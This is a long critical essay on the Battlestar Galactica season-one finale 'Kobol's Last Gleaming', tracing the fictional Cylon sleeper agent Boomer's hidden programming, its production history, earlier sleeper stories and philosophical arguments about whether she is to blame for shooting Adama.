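# Battlestar Galactica's "Kobol's Last Gleaming" and the Cylon sleeper agent

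## The two episodes and how they were made

"Kobol's Last Gleaming" is the two-part finale of the first season of *Battlestar Galactica*, Ronald D. Moore's remake of the 1978 science fiction series of the same name. It aired in Britain on 17 and 24 January 2005 and in the United States on 25 March and 1 April. Sharon "Boomer" Valerii is a military pilot who remembers growing up as an ordinary human being but is actually a machine. In the second episode, she destroys an enemy warship on her commander's orders. In the last scene, he thanks her on her return and she shoots him.

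The Cylons are machines that humans built as servants. They revolted, and after a war and forty years of silence they returned with a surprise nuclear attack on the Twelve Colonies, the planets where humanity lived. Fewer than 50,000 people are left, in a fleet of civilian ships. William Adama commands the *Galactica*, the one ageing warship that protects them. Laura Roslin, a minor cabinet secretary before the attack, is president because everyone ahead of her in the succession is dead. They have agreed that he makes the military decisions and she governs the civilians. Adama has also falsely told the survivors that he knows the way to Earth, the home of a legendary lost tribe.

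Nearly every episode opens with a few lines of text about the Cylons: man created them, they rebelled, they evolved, there are many copies, and they have a plan. Strange Horizons mocked these lines for their familiarity. The copies are the humanoid Cylons, who look and feel human. They come in a few models, each with many identical bodies. Grace Park plays every copy of the model called Number Eight, including Boomer. Boomer is a sleeper agent, placed among humans to live normally until something activates her. She doesn't know this, because false memories of a human childhood (her cover memories) keep her believing she is human.

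Viewers have known that Boomer is a Cylon since the closing scene of the 2003 miniseries that launched the show, where another copy of her appears among the Cylons. In the second regular episode, Boomer suspects that she sabotaged the ship's water supply. Mark, in *Mark Watches ‘Battlestar Galactica’*, was surprised only that the writers had taken up her Cylon nature so soon. Another Number Eight, Caprica Sharon, knows she is a Cylon. She has spent the season on the occupied planet Caprica with Karl "Helo" Agathon, a stranded *Galactica* officer who took her for Boomer and fell in love with her.

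### Part 1

The first episode starts by cutting between scenes with almost no dialogue. Adama boxes with his son Lee, call sign Apollo. The pilot Kara "Starbuck" Thrace is in bed with Gaius Baltar, the fleet's vice-president and its one great scientist. Boomer sits with a pistol in her mouth. On Caprica, Helo has worked out that his companion is a Cylon. He shoots her in the shoulder but cannot bring himself to kill her. Boomer breaks down in tears before she can fire, then has to attend a pre-flight briefing. On the flight, she and her crewmate Crashdown find Kobol, the abandoned planet that the colonists' ancestors came from.

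Boomer later tries again to shoot herself. Baltar comes into the bunk room looking for Starbuck and finds Boomer pretending to clean the gun. He knows she is a Cylon because he tested her, but he has hidden the result. With him is Head Six, a Cylon woman whom only he can see and hear. The fan encyclopedia Battlestar Wiki gives the dialogue in its entry *Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part I*. Boomer admits to dark thoughts, saying "I'm afraid I'm going to hurt someone," and feels that somebody ought to stop her. Six tells Baltar that nobody can. She says Boomer knows deep down that she is a Cylon but her conscious mind won't accept it, that her model has always been weak, and that "in the end she'll carry out her mission." Baltar then tells Boomer that "there are far worse things than death in this world" and that she should embrace what she knows to be the right decision. He kisses her forehead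 and walks out, and a shot follows within seconds.

Moore recorded a commentary on the finale, one of the post-mortems he uploaded after each episode aired, according to Studio 360's *Captain's Log* (2018). In *Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part I*, Moore explains that Baltar sees Boomer as a Cylon who is dangerous to everybody, especially him, and who is already thinking of suicide, so he "actually advocates her death". Moore calls the idea dark, almost nihilistic, and a step in Baltar's change from a clown who saves his own skin into a man who manipulates events. He doubts that even Six saw it coming. The A.V. Club's *Battlestar Galactica* review is kinder to Baltar. It agrees that he is manipulative but compares the scene to a confession or last rites, with Baltar offering Boomer the hope that she is worthy whatever she chooses. Baltar's words fit either reading. When she asks what he is telling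 her to do, he says no, and that what he says is meaningless. But he leaves a suicidal woman alone with a loaded gun, which favours Moore's account.

The bullet goes through Boomer's cheek, and accounts of the episode disagree about why. TV Tropes' *Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part 1* states as fact that her Cylon programming forced the gun aside. Battlestar Wiki treats the cause as an unanswered question and lists three possibilities: her Cylon personality interfered, her human personality lacked conviction, or she missed. The camera stays outside the door when the gun fires, so Battlestar Wiki's more cautious account is the better guide.

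Others on the ship take Boomer's wound for an accident. The production crew filmed a scene in which Lee berates her for not checking the chamber for a round, but Moore thinks it was cut for time. A passing remark in her scene with Galen Tyrol, the deck chief who has been her lover, also presents the wound as an accident. The plot needs this explanation because officers who understood what she had tried to do would hardly give her a nuclear weapon soon afterwards.

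Meanwhile, Adama and Roslin are at odds over Kobol. He sees a place where the fleet might settle, while she believes, from visions and scripture, that an artefact called the Arrow of Apollo will show the way from there to Earth. The Arrow is in a museum on Caprica. Only the fleet's one captured Cylon fighter, a Raider, can make the trip, and Adama refuses to lend it. Then three Raptors, the small transport craft that Boomer also flies, carry a survey party to Kobol and jump straight into a Cylon force. One explodes, one crash-lands with Baltar and Tyrol aboard, and one escapes to report a basestar, a Cylon mothership, above the planet. The fleet must destroy the basestar before a rescue can begin, and Starbuck proposes to do so in the Raider.

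Roslin gets to Starbuck first and tells her that Adama doesn't know where Earth is. Moore thought no other argument could have worked, because Starbuck is a surrogate daughter to Adama and would turn against him only if she learned that he had betrayed her first. During a test flight, she jumps to Caprica in the Raider. When Adama is asked where she has gone, he answers, "Home."

### Part 2

Adama has lost his best pilot and, with her, his plan of attack. Roslin admits over the radio that she sent Starbuck, and refuses to resign. Adama declares her presidency over and sends marines to her ship under his second-in-command, Saul Tigh. Adama's son Lee goes with them, but puts his gun to Tigh's head rather than help depose Roslin. She gives herself up to prevent bloodshed, and she and Lee are both arrested. Within hours, Starbuck, Roslin and Lee have all defied Adama, while Boomer does what he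 asks.

The captions of a New Zealand broadcast, in the University of Auckland's *Kobol's Last Gleaming* (2022), record the briefing. Adama finds Boomer in sickbay and asks how she is, and she says it looks worse than it is. A Cylon transponder aboard her Raptor should let her approach the basestar without drawing fire. She is to make the Cylons think that she wants to dock, fire a nuclear warhead into the loading bay and jump home at once. The Cylons will recognise the Raptor as a human craft as soon as they can see it, but the plan relies on them thinking that "you could be Cylon agents returning with a captured raptor." Boomer is in fact a Cylon agent. Before they leave, Adama tells her and her crewmate, Racetrack, that he has complete faith in both of them.

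The transponder works, but the bomb release jams. The alternative is to land inside the basestar and free the warhead by hand. Battlestar Wiki's *Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part II* lists as an open question whether Boomer sabotaged the release to force the landing. It offers no evidence that she did, and a jammed release is a fairly ordinary plot device for getting a character inside.

Boomer climbs out alone, telling Racetrack to leave without her if she is not back in five minutes. Den of Geek's *Battlestar Galactica season 1 episode 13 review* places the bomb's release before she hears voices calling her name. A crowd of women with her face surrounds her and tells her that she is confused and scared, and that it's all right. Almost as if reciting her cover memories, she replies that she is not a Cylon, that she is Sharon Valerii, that she was born on Troy, and that her parents were Catherine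 and Abraham. The copies answer that she can't fight destiny, which will catch up with her whatever she does. They tell her not to worry about them because they will see her again, and add, "We love you, Sharon. And we always will."

She runs back to the Raptor without her helmet. In a hurried exchange at the hatch, someone asks where it is and someone orders the crew not to turn around. The Raptor gets clear and the basestar blows up. Battlestar Wiki notes that the copies don't try to disarm or move the bomb, and raises the possibility that the Cylons gave up the ship on purpose, to get Boomer close to Adama as a hero. The copies' calm alone proves little, since a Cylon who dies can wake in another body, and the finale never explains why they let the ship go.

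Boomer radios that the basestar has been destroyed, and the crew in *Galactica*'s command centre cheer. The scene then changes to Caprica, where Starbuck has beaten another copy of Six in a long fight over the Arrow and runs into Helo. A woman she knows as Boomer is standing behind him. Starbuck immediately realises that the woman is a Cylon and shouts it, but Helo stops her from firing because Caprica Sharon is pregnant with his child. Starbuck now knows the truth about Sharon Valerii, but is on Caprica with no time to warn *Galactica*.

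The University of Auckland captions and Battlestar Wiki give nearly identical dialogue for the last scene. Adama congratulates Boomer and Racetrack on carrying out a difficult and dangerous mission despite any personal misgivings they "may or may not have had", and says he is very proud of them. Racetrack thanks him. Boomer says "Thank you, sir," draws a gun and shoots him twice at close range. Lee, in handcuffs a few steps away, screams, and the season ends on calls for a doctor. Viewers learn in the second season that Adama survives.

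The A.V. Club describes Boomer as discovering, "with dawning horror", that she must murder a man she looks up to. The dialogue doesn't support that reading. Her horrifying discovery on the basestar is about what she is, and between the explosion and the first shot she says nothing to suggest that she knows what she is about to do.

### Writing and filming

Moore wrote the teleplay from a story by his producing partner, David Eick, and Michael Rymer directed. It was Eick's first attempt at a television story. Moore was busy rewriting earlier episodes, and he credits Eick with the hard work of fitting together the plot's many parts. They designed the two halves as a single two-hour film. The story bible, the series planning document that Moore had presented to the network, already set out where Adama and Roslin would stand at the end.

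In early drafts, two teams went to Kobol, the second including Adama's son Lee and a squad of marines, and the cliffhanger left everyone trapped in a temple surrounded by Cylons. The budget could not cover this. Adama was shot in that version too, but while Lee was on Kobol and Roslin was still barricaded in her office. Dropping the siege brought Lee back to the fleet, where he could take part in the coup and then see his father shot. The writers also considered sending Baltar through a passage under the temple to meet a man who introduced himself as God, to be played by Dirk Benedict, who was Starbuck in the 1978 series. A network executive found this too hokey, and Moore came to agree.

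Some of the focus on Boomer came from the editing. Moore had scripted the opening as a series of extreme close-ups and included Roslin's cancer scans. Rymer and the editor, Dany Cooper, found that the scans interrupted the rhythm of cutting between paired characters, "the Sharons especially", so they moved them to the next act. The script ended the first part with the Raptor falling towards Kobol, but they ended it with Starbuck's jump to Caprica. Moore preferred their ending because the crash was standard jeopardy, while the jump was about a betrayal between two people.

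The meeting with the copies was slow and costly to film. Rymer's crew used motion control, in which a computer repeats the same camera movement exactly so that an editor can layer several takes. Park played every Number Eight, and had to move and speak to a precise rhythm in each pass so that the women would seem to share the room. She performed on a physical set, while the Raptor's flight through the basestar is computer animation. Moore first wanted the interior to be a plain white room, but the production designer, Richard Hudolin, and one of the writers talked him into something that looks half alive. To pay for all this, the producers had held down spending on earlier episodes, and the Sci Fi Channel added money.

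Critics liked the result. The A.V. Club called it "a masterwork" and read the finale as the story of Boomer's suicide "pursued through intricate, sideways means". The Den of Geek reviewer reported screaming at the television and admired the writers for not settling for a two-dimensional traitor. Twenty years later, Robinson and Mahoney (2025) devoted a podcast, *The ‘Battlestar Galactica’ Two-Part Episode That Got Us Hooked*, to the two episodes.

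## How Boomer's hidden programming works

Boomer shoots Adama at the end of a season in which something other than her conscious self seems, at times, to direct her. No character explains how this works, so viewers have to infer it from what she does, what she remembers afterwards and what the people around her fail to notice.

### The cover

Moore's (2003) *Battlestar Galactica Series Bible* gives the fullest account of Sharon's false past. Moore begins her biography with her first memory, of crawling across artificial grass towards the family cat, Mr. Perkles, which he then calls "completely fake". As far as she knows, she grew up on Troy, a small mining settlement, with a father in middle management, a mother at home and two younger brothers. She was napping on a transport to Caprica, on her way to an interview at the military academy, when gas explosions tore open Troy's protective domes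 and killed more than 200,000 people.

The disaster helps Boomer's cover story because nobody is left who could say they had never heard of her, and a background check is impossible. It also makes people kinder to her. Her instructors overlook her bad first-term grades because they want the last survivor of Troy to graduate, and the flight school takes her ahead of better candidates.

According to Moore, Sharon knew what she was and what her mission was when she boarded the transport. She was deceived herself only after she fell asleep and woke with her "cover program" running. Her childhood is therefore false, but she really lived through everything after she woke, including the grief, the nightmares, flight training and almost a year aboard *Galactica*. Moore calls Tyrol, "quite literally, her first true love". Unlike a spy who is acting, Boomer has no pretense to let slip, and her crewmates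 know her from years she actually lived.

The broadcast series keeps the outline of this backstory. Battlestar Wiki's *Flesh and Bone* article notes that Boomer believes her family died in the tragedy at Troy, and lists as an open question whether the Cylons caused it or took advantage of it. In the series bible, Moore wrote only that her purpose aboard *Galactica* would remain a mystery for some time.

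### Blackouts and resistance in "Water"

The season's second episode, "Water", begins with Boomer sitting in an equipment room in a dripping flight suit, with no idea how she got there. She finds her uniform and some explosives in a bag beside her, then checks the small arms locker and finds more detonators missing. When she wishes the deckhand Cally good evening, Cally tells her it is early morning. Soon afterwards, explosions rip open *Galactica*'s water tanks and more than 60 per cent of the ship's reserves pour into space. Some 16,000 people depend on the ship for drinking water.

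The episode never shows Boomer planting the charges, but it leaves little doubt that she did. Battlestar Wiki's *Water* concludes that a humanoid Cylon's hidden "personality" can be active without the human one knowing, and calls Boomer's confusion "genuine and complete".

The bag also contains a towel, which Mark thought suggested a good deal about how the Cylons had programmed her. The A.V. Club wondered about her clothes. Boomer thinks it is evening, yet she changes into the dress uniform that the crew need for the president's visit that morning. This may be a continuity error, or the hidden Boomer may have packed what the waking one would need. The towel supports the second explanation, since whoever packed it expected her to wake up wet. If so, the hidden Boomer can do more than carry out one violent act. She can steal explosives, get past the guards and prepare the waking Boomer to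 pass for normal a few minutes after she wakes.

Adama then sends out Raptors to look for water, and Boomer's instruments find some. Her screen reads "H2O POSITIVE", but she cannot say it aloud. While her crewmate Crashdown waits for her to speak, her hand is on the detonator of a charge under her own seat. She eventually manages to report the water, and they return to a heroes' welcome. Grace Park described the episode as "an internal struggle between her programming and her human side".

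Unlike during the blackout, Boomer is awake here, understands the reading and knows what she ought to say. The programming can apparently either take over completely or pressure her while she is conscious, and she can resist only when she is conscious. She had no chance to resist when she bombed the tanks because she was not conscious. Mark counted the report as a small victory over her nature, but he also noticed that she seems to be under Cylon control again by the episode's final moment.

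The first season doesn't explain what the last charge was for. The A.V. Club's reviewer suggested several possibilities: a target Boomer never reached, a suicide mission, a threat to her programmers, or a clue that the hidden Boomer left for the waking one. The season also shows the fleet cheering Boomer for finding water to replace what was lost when she blew up the tanks.

### Her suspicions

Moore had planned to develop this story more slowly. In the series bible, Sharon was to have "odd lapses in memory" and gradually find clues to her nature. She would fight against them and try to make a family with Tyrol and a boy called Boxey. While writing "Water", Moore decided to put her and Tyrol in a crisis immediately. Battlestar Wiki quotes his explanation from the show's official companion book.

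As a result, Boomer spends most of the season half aware of what she is. She goes straight to Tyrol about the missing explosives. He is sure someone is framing her, and he tells the investigators they will probably never find out who took them. After the search flight, she asks him to check her seat. Later she finds the word "CYLON" on her locker mirror. Battlestar Wiki's *Answered Questions from Season 1 (RDM)* concludes that she most likely wrote it herself.

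In "Flesh and Bone", the eighth episode, Boomer hums to the captured Cylon Raider as if to comfort it. Her earlier suggestions about the craft were right, and when Tyrol asks how she came up with them, she jokes that it's because she is a Cylon, which he doesn't find funny. In the same episode she walks into Baltar's laboratory and demands that he test her, so Battlestar Wiki is only partly right to describe her as aware of dark thoughts but in denial about them.

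### How the crew fail to find her

The first serious attempt to find the saboteur comes in "Litmus", the sixth episode. A copy of Aaron Doral, another humanoid model, blows himself up aboard *Galactica*, killing three people and injuring thirteen. Adama asks Sergeant Hadrian, the master-at-arms, to investigate, and she gets an independent tribunal with the power to question anyone. She works out that a Cylon or a collaborator reached the explosives through an open hatch on the hangar deck. Boomer and Tyrol had been meeting in secret, against orders, and Boomer had come through that hatch.

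Hadrian concentrates on Tyrol. His deckhands, trying to protect him, tell three different stories about where he was. Tyrol refuses to incriminate himself, and Hadrian treats his refusal as evidence against him. She eventually interrogates Adama and implies that Tyrol and Boomer are both collaborators. Adama decides the inquiry has become a witch hunt, shuts it down and has her arrested. The tribunal blames Socinus, a young deckhand who has falsely confessed to leaving the hatch open, and he goes to the brig.

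Hadrian comes closer to the truth than anyone else aboard, as Battlestar Wiki points out. She goes wrong because the deck crew are hiding Tyrol and Boomer's forbidden affair, which leads to the same lies and gaps in their accounts that treason would. By pressing on them, she discredits the only inquiry in which Boomer's name has come up. Tyrol ends the affair because an innocent man has gone to prison for it. He also begins to have doubts about Boomer, but doesn't report them.

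Baltar's Cylon detector correctly identifies Boomer in "Flesh and Bone", but he fakes a human result and tells her she has passed. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Cylon detector*, he exposes a blood sample to plutonium from a nuclear warhead, and a filter preferentially ionises synthetic molecules, giving a red result for a Cylon and green for a human. In the bible, Moore had originally planned the detector as "a complete hoax" that would let Baltar get rid of his enemies by declaring them Cylons.

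Accounts of why Baltar lies differ in detail. According to The Federalist's *Revisiting Battlestar Galactica* (2018), he lies after Head Six suggests that Boomer's programming would probably make her kill him to protect the secret. Bradley Thompson, one of the show's writers, said that Baltar doesn't know whether Cylons can pass information to one another, so he leaves things alone until he can deal with them safely. In both accounts, he fears for his life. If Six is right, the programming also makes Boomer protect her cover, but Baltar never tests the warning.

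The false result leaves Boomer worse off than if she had not been tested. She has done what a loyal officer with her suspicions should do, and the fleet's only expert has told her that she is human. By the finale she is sure that she is dangerous but cannot explain why, and the only person who knows the truth would prefer her dead.

### The last activation

In the finale, Boomer learns that she is a Cylon when she meets a crowd of women with her own face. She still shoots Adama soon afterward, so her programming doesn't depend on her ignorance, though that ignorance certainly makes her convincing to others.

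In "Water," Boomer held off an impulse in the Raptor without knowing where it came from. In the finale, she has learned that she is a Cylon, and she still fires twice. So it wasn't an understanding of her own nature that helped her in the Raptor. She may have hardly taken the news in by the time she fires, since she answered the copies by reciting her cover memories and has had only the flight home to think about it. The finale can't show what she would have done with a month's warning.

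The destruction of the basestar was equally poor evidence that Boomer was safe. The waking Boomer may have been sincerely loyal, as everything she says and does suggests. Her programming could lie dormant until something triggered it, without interfering with her work, so she could serve the fleet faithfully and still be about to kill its commander. Or the Cylons may have sacrificed the ship to get her close to Adama, which would make her success part of the attack. The officers cheering in the command centre would have seen the same thing either way. They could have learned whether the programming was gone only by seeing how she behaved after something triggered it, and none of them knew there was a trigger.

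Viewers don't know what triggers Boomer's programming either. "Water" begins after the trigger has taken effect. In the finale, the trigger could be her meeting with the copies, the sight of Adama, his words of thanks, or an older instruction to act when she had the opportunity. The meeting fits the timing best. But Boomer had told Baltar she was afraid of hurting someone before she saw any of the copies, so the instruction to kill, if there was one, may well have come before the meeting.

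### What *The Plan* adds

In October 2009, after the series had ended, Universal released *The Plan*, a film that retells the first two seasons from the Cylons' side. Jane Espenson wrote it, and Edward James Olmos, who plays Adama, directed it. Its account of Boomer is a later addition, and its central character, John Cavil, a humanoid Cylon who passes for a priest aboard *Galactica*, doesn't appear in the first season.

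In the film, Boomer's handler, Cavil, uses an elephant figurine to switch on her Cylon programming, according to Battlestar Galactica Wiki's *The Plan*. They discuss how to cripple the ship, and Boomer thinks of bombing the water tanks. According to TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 21*, Cavil also orders her to kill herself after setting off the explosives, which would explain the charge under her seat. When she instead helps the fleet find more water, he tells her to kill Adama. She attempts suicide and later botches the assassination on purpose.

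The film's account answers the question about the trigger, but it makes Boomer a different kind of sleeper. Her hidden side could be little more than a set of instructions if we had only "Water" to go on. In the film, she thinks up the plan herself and then becomes distraught because she loves Tyrol. Her human attachments survive the switch, so the two Boomers are no longer cleanly separate. The idea that she fails to kill Adama on purpose is harder to accept, because she shoots him twice at close range and nothing in the 2005 scene suggests that she is trying to spare him.

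The film doesn't explain why the copies let the bomb go off. A blog review, *The Cylons did not have "The Plan"* (2009), complains that viewers learn more about the sabotage and the shooting but nothing about why the Number Eights greeted Boomer and then let her destroy a valuable ship. The reviewer also finds it hard to believe that Cavil, with a senior pilot at his command and access to bombs, could do no better. Both complaints seem fair. The reviewer's explanation is that the writers had not worked out most of the story's big secrets during the first season. The bible is consistent with that, at least for Boomer, since its outline of the season ends with Roslin's arrest and includes no trigger and no attack on Adama.

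### Three earlier sleepers

Boomer's design combines elements that earlier stories had used separately. In Philip K. Dick's short story "Impostor" (1953), security officers arrest Spence Olham, who works on a weapons project during a war with aliens. They say he is a robot carrying a bomb, built by the aliens to kill and replace the real Olham, and that a particular phrase will set the bomb off. He has Olham's memories and is certain they are wrong. When he sees the real Olham's body, he begins to say that he must be the robot, and the bomb explodes. Olham's pursuers believe he is a robot while he does not, whereas Boomer, after her test, suspects she is a Cylon while nearly everyone trusts her. Olham's discovery also sets off the bomb as he voices it, but Boomer attacks only after she has learned what she is and flown home.

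The blackouts are closer to *The Manchurian Candidate*, Richard Condon's 1959 novel, which John Frankenheimer filmed in 1962. Communist captors condition Raymond Shaw, an American soldier in the Korean War, to kill on command and forget it afterwards. They also give the rest of his patrol a false memory that he saved their lives, and he comes home with a medal. Neither Shaw nor the people who admire him know he is an assassin. When someone suggests that he play solitaire, he plays until he sees the queen of diamonds, then obeys the next order he hears. In one scene a bartender triggers him by accident, and he jumps into a lake in Central Park because he overhears someone say to.

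Shaw is human, so his captors had to work on an existing person, whereas the Cylons could build Boomer and her past together. The other difference is that Shaw's former commander, Bennett Marco, has nightmares about what really happened and eventually works out that the trigger is the queen of diamonds. Marco needed to identify the card, because knowing that Shaw was a sleeper would not have been enough. In the film, he tries to break the trigger's hold with a pack made up entirely of queens of diamonds. Shaw then shoots his mother, who has been controlling him, and her husband, instead of the politician he was supposed to kill.

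Boomer's implanted memories closely resemble those of Rachael in Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), a predecessor the producers acknowledged. When Desai raises the comparison in Solove, Hoffman and Desai's *Battlestar Galactica Interview*, Moore says that the film was very influential and figured in the producers' discussions "from Day 1." He and Eick had been discussing how anyone would know whether they were human or Cylon, among related questions, since deciding that the Cylons would look human. Moore doesn't say that he took Boomer's memories from Rachael.

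Rachael is a replicant, an artificial human whose maker, Eldon Tyrell, gave her his niece's memories so that she would believe she is human. She has a false childhood but is not a sleeper agent, because she has no mission and no hidden programming to trigger. Rick Deckard, whose job is to hunt replicants, identifies her with a test that takes more than a hundred questions. When she later brings a childhood photograph to his flat to prove him wrong, he describes memories she has never told anyone, and she realises that they belong to someone else.

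## Whose loyalties are Boomer's, and is she to blame?

After Boomer shoots Adama, everyone aboard *Galactica* knows she is a Cylon, and she has no cover left to protect. So her behaviour from then on is better evidence of her loyalties than anything in the first season.

Battlestar Wiki's *Resistance (episode)* describes Boomer's last days aboard Galactica, in the fourth episode of the second season. Tigh, who commands while Adama is unconscious, suspects that Tyrol is also a Cylon and locks him in Boomer's cell. When she tries to hug Tyrol, he says he will kill her if she touches him. Baltar arrives, supposedly to test Tyrol's blood, and injects him with a toxin. He tells Boomer that he hid her test result, and that he will save Tyrol only if she says how many Cylons remain in the fleet. She says eight, and Baltar revives him. Battlestar Wiki points out that she may have made the number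 up under pressure, but either way she was willing to give up other Cylons to save a man who had just threatened to kill her.

Soon afterwards, guards lead her to a new cell through a jeering crowd. Cally steps forward and shoots her in the abdomen, and she dies telling Tyrol that she loves him. The production crew modelled the scene on Jack Ruby's killing of Lee Harvey Oswald, and had the extras watch the footage to copy the guards' reactions. Her shipmates are angry with her but never settle what they think she is. Tigh calls her "the assassin", which implies that she chose to kill. Others call her a "toaster", slang for a Cylon, which implies that she is a machine and can't be blamed.

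Boomer wakes in a new body on Caprica, as humanoid Cylons do, and the Cylons there hail her as a hero. In "Downloaded", later in the same season, she has moved back into her old apartment and still says "us" when she means humans. "I didn't pretend to feel something so I could screw people over," she says of *Galactica*'s crew. She says that she loved them, and that she betrayed them because she is "a lying machine". Saying this is much riskier than accepting the praise, because D'Anna, a copy of the model called Number Three, is considering having her boxed, which means storing her memories without a body to wake in.

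Boomer loved the crew, or at least nothing she does after the shooting suggests otherwise. She also blames herself, but this is weaker evidence that she is guilty, because people feel terrible even about harm they cause by accident. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling agent-regret and gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own.

### Dunn's "Being Boomer"

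The fullest discussion of Boomer's loyalties is the philosopher George A. Dunn's essay "Being Boomer", in Eberl's *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008). Dunn starts with Baltar's Cylon detector, whose two results Baltar describes as "a normal human being" and "an evil Cylon". Whether Boomer is a Cylon is a matter of fact, like the colour of her eyes, and the detector can establish it. But "normal" and "evil" are judgments about which side is good, and Dunn doubts that Boomer would have accepted "evil Cylon" as a description of herself even if Baltar had told her the truth. Similarly, Dunn argues that she can use "Cylon" as an insult in her outburst in "Downloaded" only because she still judges Cylons by human standards.

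According to Dunn, a life's purpose can mean either the ends a person embraces or the ends for which somebody made her. Roslin believes that scripture foretold her role as leader, and she is glad to play it, so the two don't conflict for her. Boomer wants to serve the ship, deserve her friends' respect and be with Tyrol, but her makers want her to destroy all that. Dunn considers the first set of ends Boomer's own because she endorses them, even though she never deliberately chose them.

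He then offers two diagnoses. The first draws on the Manichaeans, an ancient religious sect who believed that good and evil powers fight over each person, and that the soul belongs to the good side even while an evil power drives the body to sin. On this reading, Boomer is a loyal human who is sometimes overpowered by an alien will. She is a victim of what her body does, so she is innocent.

The other diagnosis comes from Socrates, who held that people never do wrong knowingly, but only because they are mistaken about what is good for them. The Cylons think they are the heroes of the story and that humanity may not deserve to survive. If they are right, Boomer's mistake is her love for humans. D'Anna takes this view when she calls Boomer "a broken machine who thinks she's human". The Cylons wouldn't blame Boomer for this mistake, though they might box her if she proved incurable.

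Dunn thinks no further fact about Boomer could decide between the two diagnoses. He compares them to the drawing that can be seen as either an old woman or a young one. Boomer therefore has to choose which ends to endorse. Dunn takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that this capacity to choose is the core of being a person. Kant warns against handing the choice to an outside authority, such as nature, society or destiny.

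By the end of the essay, Dunn thinks Boomer has done this. She and Caprica Six, the Cylon who seduced Baltar to get at the Colonies' defences, persuade the other Cylons to try living alongside humans on a planet called New Caprica. The attempt turns into a brutal occupation. Boomer concludes that the two peoples "were not meant to be together" and sides with the Cylons, accepting a destiny that she "didn't so much choose as simply grew weary of fighting". When she later threatens to break the neck of Hera, Caprica Sharon's half-human baby, Dunn suspects the violence is really aimed at Boomer herself. He is judging her later surrender, and doesn't say whether she is to blame for shooting Adama.

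The two diagnoses are less evenly matched on that question than on her identity. Socrates's theory is about people who do what they mistakenly think is good, but as far as anyone can tell, Boomer never thought it was good to shoot Adama. The theory might explain why she loves the crew, if the Cylons are right about humanity, but it can't explain why she shot a man she loved. The Manichaean reading at least describes people who do things they don't think are good.

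### Are her loyalties her own?

Dunn's idea that Boomer's ends are hers because she endorses them is close to the theory in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt noticed that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined an addict who craves a drug but wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order volition. When the craving wins anyway, the addict can truthfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. An addict who is delighted with his addiction can't say this, and Frankfurt thought he might be morally responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have stopped himself.

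Boomer most resembles the unwilling addict in "Water", when she struggles to report what her instruments have found while her hand rests on a detonator. She shows no struggle when she shoots Adama. Perhaps she was conscious and the programming overpowered her, in which case, under Frankfurt's theory, the force behind the shots was not hers. Or perhaps the waking Boomer was absent, as she was when she bombed the water tanks. Then the shooting was more like something a sleepwalker does, and excusing her hardly requires a theory of the will.

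The main objection to this defence is that the Cylons gave Boomer both her impulse to kill Adama and her love for him. If the impulse is foreign to her because they put it there, her love should count as foreign for the same reason. Her wish to be the sort of person who loves him doesn't answer the objection, because the Cylons could have built that in too. Dunn himself attributes her attachment to the crew to Cylon programming.

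Frankfurt answered that origins don't matter. He later wrote that a manipulator could give someone an entirely new character, and she would still be responsible for what it led her to do. He argued that we are all products of circumstances we didn't control. A child who grows up patriotic because her parents raised her that way has real loyalties, and we don't ask her to prove that she would have formed them on her own.

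Alfred Mele disagreed in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things, until her dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up as devoted as Ann and endorses her new devotion wholeheartedly. If only a person's present state of mind mattered, Ann and Beth would be equally self-governing. Mele thought they plainly were not, because the brainwashers had bypassed Beth's own ability to assess and revise her values.

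In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also argue that responsibility depends on a person's history. In their account, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that can respond to reasons and that they have made their own. People make a process their own by learning to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world, and by accepting that others may fairly praise or resent them for those choices. They must come to this view on the basis of appropriate evidence, so having the whole outlook installed overnight would not make them responsible.

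These theories damage Boomer's claim to some of her loyalties more than others. Her attachment to her parents on Troy rests entirely on cover memories, but her attachment to Tyrol and Adama comes at least partly from really serving with them. The Cylons may have designed her to be affectionate, but they didn't write her history with Tyrol in advance. Her instructors and officers also praised and criticised her for years, which is roughly how Fischer and Ravizza think people come to take responsibility for themselves. Her love for the crew therefore looks much more like Ann's devotion than her attachment to her parents does.

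Mele's example is more awkward for Boomer if we accept the earlier Sharon of Moore's series bible, who knew her mission before the cover program began. The Cylons would then have replaced a Sharon who already had values and sided with them, much as the brainwashers replaced Beth's values. Mele made an exception for people who arrange their own conditioning, so it would matter whether the earlier Sharon volunteered. The broadcast episodes never mention her, so the argument shouldn't rely on her much.

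If programmed loyalties never belonged to the person who has them, the other Cylons would be excused for attacking the Colonies, since they didn't choose their origins either. In another essay in the same book, Robert Arp and Tracie Mahaffey argue that Cylons are persons, because they reason, communicate, feel and form relationships, and that we must therefore hold them accountable for killing billions of people. Boomer can still be defended on the narrower ground that the shooting went against everything she cared about, whereas Caprica Six believed in her mission when she carried it out.

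### Blame for the shooting

Although these philosophers disagree about Boomer's love for the crew, they would probably agree that she isn't to blame for the shooting. Frankfurt would say that she didn't identify with the impulse, and Mele that it came from conditioning that bypassed her judgment. Fischer and Ravizza would add that she had never accepted responsibility for the hidden programming, and that nothing in the scene suggests it would have responded to a good reason to stop. The dispute about history matters more to whether she deserves credit for destroying the basestar. She deserves a good deal if her devotion to the fleet is her own, but little if it was only the Cylons' disguise.

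She could still be to blame for something she did earlier. In 1956, New York's highest court allowed a charge of criminal negligence against Emil Decina, who had an epileptic seizure while driving and killed four children. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he knew he was prone to seizures and drove anyway. Boomer knew she had a gap in her memory from before the water tanks exploded, and by the finale she was afraid of hurting someone, but she still carried a gun when she went to see the fleet's commander.

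But she had tried to deal with the danger. She confided in Tyrol, asked Baltar for a test and, when he lied about the result, told him that she ought to be stopped. A driver whose doctor had falsely cleared him would have a much better defence than Decina. Her silence on the way back from the basestar is harder to excuse, because by then she had met her copies and could have warned Racetrack or asked someone to take her gun. But she had very little time, she was in shock, and we don't know how much control she had over herself. If this was a failure, I think it was much less serious than attempted murder.

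*The Plan* makes Boomer harder to excuse. If she aimed badly on purpose, as the film suggests, she had some control over the gun, and it is fair to ask why she fired at all.
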